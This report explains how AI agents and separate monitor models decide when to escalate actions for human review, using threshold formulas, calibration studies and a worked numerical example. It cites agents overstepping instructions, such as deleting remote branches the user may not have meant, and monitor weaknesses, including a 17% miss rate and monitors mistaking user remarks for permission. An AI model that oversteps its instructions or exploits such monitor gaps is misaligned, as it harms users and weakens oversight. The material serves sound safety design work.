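# When an AI System Should Ask for Human Review: Setting the Threshold When Reviewers' Attention Is Limited

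## What does an AI system decide when it asks a person to review?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages and calling other software. Many agents can also stop before an action and ask a person to look at it. An *escalation* is a system's request that a person review a case before, or instead of, the system acting alone. Every escalation takes some of a reviewer's time, and every harmful action that goes ahead without one does damage that a review might have prevented. Anyone who runs an agent therefore needs a rule for when it should ask.

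### A command that is probably harmless

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to get an unfamiliar project running, and the agent is about to run `python3 setup.py`. Many Python projects install themselves this way, and the command nearly always does only that, but it runs whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that a person who approves the command also approves code that the approval prompt does not show. Any damage may be hard to find afterwards. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, notes that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the code that the agent delivers.

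Sometimes it is clear what a command will do but unclear whether the person wanted it. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user told Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

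In either case the system can act, ask or refuse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to build this choice into software. Fixed rules first block actions that are always too dangerous, further rules allow low-risk actions, and a person decides on the rest. The rules sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

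Refusing an action also has a drawback, because the agent must then find another way to do the work or leave it undone. The drawback is small when another way exists. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, the agent is told why and usually finds a different approach. The system turns to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The calculation is simplest if we leave out refusal and assume that every action either goes ahead or goes to a reviewer.

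The *escalation threshold* is the estimated probability of an incident at or above which the system asks for review. A product that asks every time has a threshold of zero, and such products are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how 15 systems seek approval while an agent runs, and most of them prompt the user on every command or every call to outside software. Claude Code was one of them, but in August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default on several plans after finding that users approved 97% of the prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

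### Four outcomes

An *incident* is an action that would cause real harm if it went ahead unreviewed. The system has to decide whether to escalate an action to a reviewer before anyone knows whether it is an incident, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below come from an imaginary day on which an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them incidents, and the system escalates 28.

| | The system escalates | The system acts alone |
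|---|---|---|
| **Incident** | Hit: 5 actions. Costs a review, and the reviewer can stop the harm. | Miss: 5 actions. Costs the full harm. |
| **Harmless action** | False alarm: 23 actions. Costs a review and prevents nothing. | Correct pass: 967 actions. Costs nothing. |

Several rates follow from the table, and they are easy to confuse because they divide by different totals:

- The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are true incidents, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%.
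- The *hit rate* is the share of incidents that the system escalates, here 5 in 10, or 50%.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that the system escalates, here 23 in 990, or 2.3%.
- *Precision* is the share of escalated cases that are true incidents, here 5 in 28, or about 18%.

A reviewer notices the system's precision, which is the share of its requests that were worth reviewing. If 23 of 28 requests are pointless, it will matter little to the reviewer that the system left 97.7% of harmless actions alone.

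A hit puts the incident in front of a person, who may still approve it. The *catch rate*, h, is the probability that the reviewer stops a true incident they see. With h = 0.8, the reviewer would stop four of the five hits in the table on average. The catch rate can be far lower. In an experiment Anthropic ran on its own product, paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

### From a risk score to a probability

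A *risk score* is any number that tends to rise with the danger of an action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used the company's model Claude to score 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). Routine checks of a computer system's health averaged 1.1, and putting bug fixes into live web applications averaged 3.6. Scores like these rank actions but do not give the probability that an action is an incident, which is needed to judge whether reviewing the action is worth the reviewer's time.

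The missing property is *calibration*, which means that a system's stated probabilities match what happens. Among all the actions to which a calibrated system gives a 10% risk, about one in ten results in an incident. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on decisions with a recorded true answer, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking or a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction and then either implemented it or escalated. In some runs they also told the model how accurate such a prediction would be, which showed how its escalation rate changed with accuracy. They then used that relationship to infer each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without being told.

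The estimate of accuracy was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's implicit estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low (loans) to 27 points too high (toxic comments). None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026, and predicting a hotel cancellation is quite different from judging a shell command, so the 66% should not be assumed to apply to current agents. Anyone can repeat the measurement on a current agent, and the result matters because a system that underestimates its risk of error asks for review too rarely even when its threshold is right.

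DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju put their threshold on the probability that the agent is right, so their agent escalates when that probability falls below the threshold. If the threshold is instead on the probability of an incident, the system escalates when that probability reaches or exceeds it. For example, escalating when the system is less than 95% sure that an action is safe is the same as escalating when it puts the risk above 5%.

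The base rate is hard to observe because someone has to judge which actions did harm, or would have done. Anthropic found that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible. That is close to the 1% in the table, but it measures irreversibility rather than harm. An email to a customer is irreversible, for example, and almost all such emails are fine.

### The agent's own request and the separate monitor

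An agent can decide for itself when to ask a person. In a sample of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Of the agent's stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 11% were to request approval before an action. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

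The alternative is a separate monitor that watches the agent and flags its actions. The automatic check in Claude Code is a second model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Its designers withhold the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken one cannot affect its decision. According to Anthropic, this monitor blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With only 52 cases, a single miss changes the second rate by about two percentage points. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

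A monitor can also judge a command by its effects instead of its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes one that runs each command in an isolated copy of the system, then passes the observed changes to an independent approver. If the approver blocks the command, the monitor rolls the changes back. This helps with commands like `python3 setup.py`, whose text reveals almost nothing about what they will do.

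The decision works the same way whether the agent itself or a separate monitor asks for review. In both cases, an estimate of the probability of an incident is compared with a threshold, and the same four outcomes are possible, with the same consequences. The two cases differ in how accurate the estimate is and when it is likely to be wrong. An agent has more information about its own plan than a monitor does, but if it has misread an instruction such as "clean up old branches", the same misreading makes the deletion look safe to it. A monitor may not make the same mistake. From here on, "the system" means whichever of the two asks for review.

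### One person, many machines

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *supervisory control*, a person oversees largely automatic systems and intervenes at intervals. The term also names the field that studies this arrangement. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, describes it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically, and gives power plants and modern aircraft as examples. A text on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Answering an escalation mostly involves diagnosing and intervening, and the supervisor does not choose when it happens.

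Remote operators of delivery robots do this work today. According to *Attune* (2026), they can either watch the camera feeds continuously or respond to alerts as exceptions arise. In the mathematical model in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (2018), tasks arrive one after another, and a controller assigns each to the operator or the machine. The choice depends on how likely the operator is to succeed, which changes with the operator's state.

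People who run several coding agents are now in much the same position. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers experienced in running several agents. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and the interviews revealed cases where agents had stalled or were waiting for input without the developer noticing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, describe two agents that have stopped at the same time to ask the same person a question. One is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is working on a checkout and needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats this kind of oversight as a problem of allocating scarce attention, in which an escalation policy balances the burden of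 interrupting someone against the risk of letting the agent act.

The parallel is incomplete. A plant operator's job is to watch the plant, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent has to oversee it while pursuing some goal of their own.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes a reviewer's load with three terms. The *arrival rate* is the number of requests that come in per hour, the *service rate* is the number the reviewer can handle per hour, and *utilisation* is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. A reviewer who receives six requests an hour and can handle twelve has a utilisation of 0.5. If utilisation stays above 1, the backlog keeps growing. The threshold is one of the few ways to control the arrival rate, and some companies already use it that way. Wang and colleagues cite the restaurant-booking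 company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents have escalation thresholds that can change when staffing is tight.

### The running example

One set of numbers will serve throughout, so that the threshold can be seen to move as each consideration comes in.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 a day |
| Base rate | 1%, or 10 incidents and 990 harmless actions a day |
| Loss from a missed incident (L) | 100 units |
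| Cost of one review (c) | 1 unit |
| Reviewer | one person, 12 reviews an hour for 8 hours, or 96 a day |
| Risk signal for harmless actions | normal distribution, mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| Risk signal for incidents | normal distribution, mean 2, standard deviation 1 |

At twelve reviews an hour, each review takes five minutes. If a unit stands for five minutes of the reviewer's time, missing an incident is equivalent to losing a little more than a full working day.

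If the system never asks for review, ten incidents go through each day and cost 1,000 units in total. If it always asks, and reviewers catch every incident, the reviews also cost 1,000 units a day and require more than ten reviewers. The system can therefore reduce the total cost only by choosing which actions to escalate.

The system decides which actions to escalate using the risk signal, a single number that summarizes the evidence in a case. Signals for harmless actions and incidents have the same spread, but the incidents' average is two standard deviations higher. The two groups overlap, so no cut-off separates them cleanly. At the midpoint between the averages, about 16% of harmless actions score higher and about 16% of incidents score lower. A cut-off at the incidents' average would escalate half of the incidents and 2.3% of the harmless actions. The imaginary day in the table of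 outcomes uses these rates, with the counts rounded, to show how a cut-off determines the counts, not to recommend that cut-off.

All of these numbers are invented for illustration, and they are round so that the sums are easy to check. The example also uses a single value of L for every incident, whereas the damage from real incidents ranges from a lost scratch file to a deleted production database.

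The report first calculates a cut-off for asking by weighing one review against the loss it might prevent, as if the reviewer had unlimited time. It then introduces the base rate and the *evidence threshold*, which is the same cut-off expressed as the strength of evidence in the case itself, before the base rate is taken into account. Next, it accounts for the queue by adding a *price of attention*, the loss that one more review causes across all the other cases. Research on people who supervise machines shows what that attention is like in practice. Two ways of using less of it are to gather more evidence before asking and to answer waiting requests in a better order. All these steps assume that the reviewer's catch rate is fixed. *Alert fatigue*, the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as alerts accumulate, makes the catch rate depend on the threshold, so the best threshold has to be recalculated.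 The report ends with how to set and correct a threshold in a running system, and how far models of this kind can be trusted to set it.

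## When is a single review worth its cost?

A review is worthwhile if, on average, it prevents at least as much loss as it causes. We assume for now that the reviewer has unlimited time.

### The break-even probability

Let q be the probability that an action is an incident, given everything the system knows about it. If the system acts alone, the expected loss is q × L. If it asks, the review costs c, and an incident still gets through with probability 1 − h, so the expected loss is c + q × (1 − h) × L. Asking costs no more than acting when

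q × h × L ≥ c, which is the same as q ≥ c / (h × L).

The fraction c / (h × L) is the escalation threshold. In the running example, with a reviewer who catches every incident (h = 1), it is 1/100, or 1%. A hundred reviews of actions at that risk cost 100 units and prevent, on average, one loss of 100 units.

Incidents and harmless actions are equally likely to produce a risk signal of 1, which lies midway between their average signals, so at that signal the probability of an incident stays at the base rate of 1%. Higher signals raise it above 1%, so the system should escalate every action with a signal of 1 or more. It would then escalate about 8 incidents a day (84% of them) and 157 harmless actions (16%). The total of about 165 requests a day is far more than the 96 that the reviewer can handle. This threshold is set for single cases, without regard to the reviewer's capacity.

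If someone did answer all 165 requests, the day would cost about 324 units: 165 for the reviews and 159 for the 1.6 incidents that the system missed. Never asking and always asking would each cost 1,000. The reviews would therefore be worth their cost even though only about 5% of the requests would concern a real incident.

The threshold depends on the loss, so it should differ from one action to another. If an agent might delete a scratch file worth 5 units, it should ask for review when the risk reaches 20%. If it might delete a production database worth 10,000 units, it should ask at 0.01%. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) similarly concludes that, for software that reads invoices and bank statements, no single confidence threshold suits fields whose errors have different consequences.

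### Reviewers who make mistakes

A lower catch rate raises the threshold, because a review that often misses the incident is worth less. With h = 0.8 the threshold in the running example is 1/80, or 1.25%.

Reviewers can also block actions that were fine. Let f be the probability that the reviewer blocks a harmless action, and B the cost of doing so. Asking now carries an extra expected cost of (1 − q) × f × B, and the threshold becomes

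(c + f × B) / (h × L + f × B).

The numerator and denominator increase by the same amount, which raises the threshold because it is a fraction smaller than 1. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions at a cost of 10 units each, the threshold rises from 1% to about 1.5%.

| Reviewer | Threshold | Requests a day | Incidents escalated | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1% | 165 | 84% | 324 |
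| Wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions | 1.5% | 121 | 79% | 391 |
| Catches 80% of incidents | 1.25% | 140 | 81% | 490 |
| Catches 13.6% of incidents | 7.4% | 26 | 49% | 960 |

The last row uses the catch rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. At that rate, even the best threshold lowers the cost by only 4% compared with never asking.

Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to order a test. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the same formula for the probability of disease at which a test becomes worthwhile, with the test's sensitivity in place of h, its false-positive rate in place of f, and the harm of treating a healthy patient in place of B. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) had earlier derived two thresholds for this choice in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease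 is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the upper one, and tests first if it is between them.

A system that can refuse an action also has two thresholds: it acts at low risk, asks at medium risk and refuses at high risk. Suppose that refusing a harmless action costs 10 units and refusing an incident costs nothing. With a perfect reviewer, refusing is better than asking only above a risk of 90%. Fewer than one in a hundred incidents in the running example produce a signal that strong, so leaving out refusal makes little difference. With a catch rate of 80%, however, the system should refuse at any risk above 30%, because the reviewer misses one in five incidents. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the system should act below a risk of 7.4%, refuse above 9.3% and ask only in between.

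### Where the rule comes from

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition program that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the program should reject whenever the probability of the positive class lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers "positive" when that probability is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between.

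The program can treat probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 the same way, since both are above 0.8. Similarly, a system with an escalation threshold of 1% only has to determine whether an action's risk is above or below 1%. That is easier than estimating every risk exactly, though it still requires accuracy near the threshold. Chow's formula assigns a single penalty to rejection and has no term for a person getting the rejected case wrong. Adding h, f and B accounts for that error.

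In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) asked when software should act on a guess about what its user wants. His example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. His team first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

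Horvitz assigned a value, or utility, to each of four outcomes: the software acts or does not act, and the user wants the action or does not. The expected utility of acting is the average over the two possible states of the user, weighted by their probabilities, and the same goes for not acting. Plotted against the probability that the user wants the action, each is a straight line. The lines cross at the threshold, which works out as

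(harm of acting when unwanted) / (harm of acting when unwanted + benefit of acting when wanted).

The escalation rule is a special case in which "acting" means asking for a review. An unneeded request does harm c, and a needed one brings a net benefit of h × L − c. These sum to h × L, so the threshold is again c / (h × L).

Horvitz added a third line for the option of asking the user, which created two thresholds. One separates doing nothing from asking, and the other separates asking from acting. Users of LookOut could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. An agent's thresholds run in the opposite direction because its probability measures danger, so it acts alone when the probability is low, while LookOut acted when it was high.

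Horvitz also let the utilities depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold should rise. It should fall when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the software fails to help. In his framework, c can therefore change over the course of a day, even for a single user.

### The thresholds that language models use

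In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove a version of the rule for an agent that estimates the probability p that its own prediction is right. Escalating costs a fixed amount of human labour. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and a larger amount, the error cost, if it is wrong. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − p) × error cost, which exceeds the labour cost when

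p < 1 − (labour cost / error cost).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 99%, which corresponds to an incident probability of 1%. The theorem assumes that p is calibrated and that the reviewer makes no mistakes.

To find the thresholds language models use in practice, they took the runs whose prompts included a sentence about accuracy, such as one reporting that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. They measured the escalation rate at each level of accuracy, usually over 250 scenarios, and fitted a straight line through the results. They then found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below gives the cost of an error, measured in reviews, that would justify that threshold.

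| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

No model had been told the costs at this stage, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a developer who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would cut the implied cost of an error from 11 reviews to about 2 without changing any setting. In the running example, an error costs 100 reviews, and the first six models in the table would all act alone too often. The other two have thresholds above 100%, which means that, according to the fitted line, they escalate more than half the time even when the prediction is certain to be right.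 Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the thresholds. They told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold, and counted how often each model made the right choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
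| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely improved Qwen3.5-9B's decisions unless the model also reasoned at length before answering. Fine-tuning it worked better. The training examples showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The fine-tuned model made the right choice almost every time, even on film recommendations, which the training examples did not cover.

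With the sentence about accuracy removed, the share of right choices fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of four. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. Training had taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate its own chance of being right. That estimate is the harder part, since software can apply the rule in one line of code.

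*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that had to rely on their own estimates. The models could answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost points, with a penalty that ranged from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. GPT-5-mini was one of the ten, although it had responded to stated costs in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment. A likely reason is that they gave it the accuracy, whereas here it had to estimate its own.

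The researchers then decided for the models whether to answer or abstain, by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But the method did not correct the stated confidence itself, and all ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining.

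### What a wrong estimate costs

A second theorem in *Act or Escalate?* covers an agent whose confidence is always too high or too low by the same amount. If the agent is overconfident by five percentage points and its threshold is set at 99%, it escalates only when its true chance of being right is below 94%. The expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction.

In the running example, overconfidence of five points raises the real escalation threshold from 1% to 6%. The system then sends only about 32 requests a day and misses almost half of the incidents, and the daily cost rises from 324 to about 501 units. Underconfidence of five points is worse, because the system's confidence never exceeds 95%. It never reaches the 99% it needs to act without review, so it asks about all 1,000 actions. A bias of this size is very damaging when the threshold is close to certainty, though it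 would hardly matter at a threshold of 50%.

Studies of agents have found biases much larger than five points, mostly towards overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked each model to review the solutions and estimate the probability that they worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
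|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar gap in long web-research tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its chances on command-line tasks before starting, by 13 to 41 points. All these figures concern whether a task will succeed. Most failed tasks do no harm, so an agent could be badly wrong about its success and still judge danger well. Still, the studies show that an agent's confidence needs checking before anyone compares it with a threshold.

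If the bias is stable, an operator can remove it by recalibration, which means comparing past estimates with what happened and adjusting new estimates accordingly. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the average gap between its stated and actual success rates fell from 42 percentage points to 1. But the recalibrated estimates were no more useful for distinguishing good solutions from bad ones, because recalibration does not change how the estimates rank them. In random pairs of one working and one failed solution, the model had given the working one the higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarly, if a system gave every action in the running example a risk of 1%, its estimates would be perfectly calibrated but would not help an operator choose which actions to review.

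Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs, rather than judge whether the solution was correct, raised the figure from 55% to 64% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 3 Pro, but did not raise it for GPT-5.2-Codex. With only 100 tasks, these gains could be due to chance.

There is also some doubt about what a model's stated confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence, then let them choose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In four models, he also examined the internal probabilities assigned to the possible answers. After calibration, these followed correctness more closely. A low stated confidence may therefore mostly reflect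 the model's existing inclination to hold back. This gives operators a reason to prefer the internal probabilities when deciding what to escalate, but many commercial models do not reveal them.

Confirming that a system is calibrated near a threshold of 1% takes a lot of data. Lonkar cites a rule of thumb that if n independent cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n (with 95% confidence). So if a system rates 300 actions as safe and all of them turn out to be harmless, that is only just enough to show that the risk among such actions is below 1%. The actions must also be independent, so 300 from a single session in which the agent kept doing much the same thing are weaker evidence.

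### Uncertain costs and linked actions

The cost of a review is fairly easy to measure. For a content-moderation system, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculates it as the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly rate. The loss from an incident is harder to estimate, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that methods like Chow's depend on costs that people usually do not know.

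A rough estimate of the loss may be good enough. Suppose the true loss in the running example is 100 units but the operator believes it is 50. The operator sets the threshold at 2% instead of 1%, and the daily cost rises from 324 to 353 units, or 9%. An operator who believes the loss is 200 sets the threshold at 0.5%, and the cost again rises by about 9%. These increases are small because, near the best threshold, a small change in the threshold changes the cost of reviews and the cost of missed incidents by similar amounts in opposite directions. Overconfidence of five points, by comparison, raises the daily cost by 55%, so an operator with limited time to set the threshold should spend most of it checking the probabilities.

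The rule also treats each action as a separate case, but an agent's mistakes often come in groups. Suppose the agent told to "clean up old branches" is about to delete ten of them, and the deletions are either all right or all wrong depending on whether it understood the instruction. A single review of the whole plan could prevent ten losses, so it is worth doing at a tenth of the usual threshold, or 0.1% in the running example. Ten separate reviews would take ten times as much of the reviewer's attention, and the reviewer would learn almost nothing new after the first. If the risk is 0.5%, a system that applies the rule to each deletion separately deletes all ten branches without asking, when it should have asked for one review of the plan. The reviewer's mistakes come in groups too, since a person who misreads the plan and approves it lets all ten deletions through.

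## How does a low rate of true incidents change the threshold?

A low rate of true incidents does not change the escalation threshold, c / (h × L), because the base rate does not appear in it. If incidents in the running example became ten times rarer, the system should still ask for review whenever it puts an action's risk at 1% or more. But the action itself would have to look more suspicious before its risk reached 1%. Designers of alarms often say that a detector of rare events needs a stricter cut-off, and they are right about this second threshold, the evidence threshold.

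### Deriving the evidence threshold

The probability that an action is an incident depends on how common incidents are and on what the system has noticed about this action. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two, and it is simplest when written in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the action were an incident than if it were harmless. Bayes' rule is then

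odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

If p now stands for the base rate, the odds before the evidence are p / (1 − p). The system should ask when the odds after the evidence reach the escalation threshold, which in odds is c / (h × L − c). Rearranging gives

likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − p) / p × c / (h × L − c).

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold. Its first factor depends only on the base rate. Its second factor, the cost ratio, is the cost of an unneeded review divided by the net benefit of a needed one. If the reviewer sometimes blocks harmless actions, the numerator of the cost ratio becomes c + f × B.

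This is the standard threshold formula of signal detection theory. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) reports that engineers first developed the theory to measure how well electronic receivers detect noisy radio signals, and that psychologists then applied it to human perception. The theory separates a detector's *sensitivity* (d′) from its *criterion* (β). Sensitivity is how well the evidence distinguishes the two kinds of case, and the criterion is how much evidence the detector requires before it responds. In the running example, d′ is 2, which is the distance between the average signals of incidents and harmless actions. A change in the base rate changes the best criterion but not the sensitivity.

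### Incidents become ten times rarer

At a base rate of 1%, the evidence threshold is 99 × 1/99 = 1, so the cut-off is still a signal of 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, the evidence threshold is 999 × 1/99, or about 10, so the cut-off rises to a signal of 2.16.

| Base rate | Evidence threshold | Signal cut-off | Requests a day | Incidents escalated | Precision | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
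| 10% | 0.09 | −0.20 | 620 | 99% | 16% | 759 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.00 | 165 | 84% | 5.1% | 324 |
| 0.1% | 10.1 | 2.16 | 16 | 44% | 2.7% | 72 |
| 0.1%, old cut-off kept | 1 | 1.00 | 159 | 84% | 0.5% | 175 |

When the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the best cut-off becomes stricter. Precision drops from about 5% to under 3%, and the system escalates 44% of incidents instead of 84%. Both figures are lower even though each cut-off is the best one for its base rate. With only one incident a day, going back to the old cut-off would catch 0.4 more incidents on average, which would prevent 40 units of loss, but the roughly 143 extra reviews would add 143 units.

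Keeping the old cut-off would be worse than having no reviewer. The loss would be 175 units a day, compared with 100 if every action were let through. An operator who watched only the number of requests would not notice the problem, because that number falls just from 165 to 159. Nearly all the requests concern harmless actions, and the number of harmless actions has barely changed.

### Probabilities that are out of date

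In practice, a system's probabilities are calibrated on past data, so they become inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose the system learned its probabilities when 1% of actions were incidents, and the rate has since fallen to 0.1%. The system still assigns a 1% risk to an action with a signal of 1, but the true risk is now 0.1%.

The operator can correct this by multiplying the odds behind each estimate by the new odds of an incident divided by the old (here about one tenth) and keeping the threshold at 1%. Alternatively, the operator can leave the estimates alone and raise the threshold to about 9%. Both methods send the same cases to review. Using them together corrects twice, and the system will then escalate fewer than one incident in ten.

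The same correction is necessary when the training data contained an artificial share of incidents. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, as Horvitz's team did for LookOut. If such a classifier is then used where only 1% of cases are incidents, a reported risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of 1%, a reported 90% to about 8%, and a reported 99% to 50%.

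All of this assumes that incidents have become rarer but otherwise look the same, which may be false. If the operator has removed a permission that allowed the most obvious incidents, the remaining ones will tend to give weaker signals, so the system's sensitivity will have fallen along with the base rate.

### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge what an alarm means. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 99, but those odds started at 1 to 9,999.

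He then applied the calculation to software that detects intruders in a computer network. He imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that produces a million log records a day. It has two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. One security officer, who also has other duties, responds to the alarms.

| Share of intrusions detected | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
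|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Missing three in ten intrusions lowers the share of alarms that are real only from 66% to 58%, whereas a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand reduces it to almost nothing. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms rather than its ability to recognise intrusions. He found that in published tests, the detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some that looked for known patterns came close to the required rate, though he doubted that the results would hold outside the tests.

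He also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers produce more records without a proportionate increase in intruders. Likewise, in the running example, if the agent took 10,000 actions a day instead of 1,000 and there were still ten incidents, the base rate would be 0.1% and the evidence threshold would be 10.

In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) describe the same problem in cars. Because collisions are rare, the probability of a collision, given a warning, can be quite low even when the device is sensitive and has few false alarms. They add that experience with other technologies confirms that drivers dislike false warnings.

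### One alert in ten thousand

Axelsson worked from assumptions, but security teams now have a measured figure. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that only about 0.01% of alerts are linked to true attacks. They take it as a sign that Axelsson's constraint still holds.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the team that protects a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, its network monitor raised 14,429,534 alerts, of which 1,114 belonged to attacks that succeeded.

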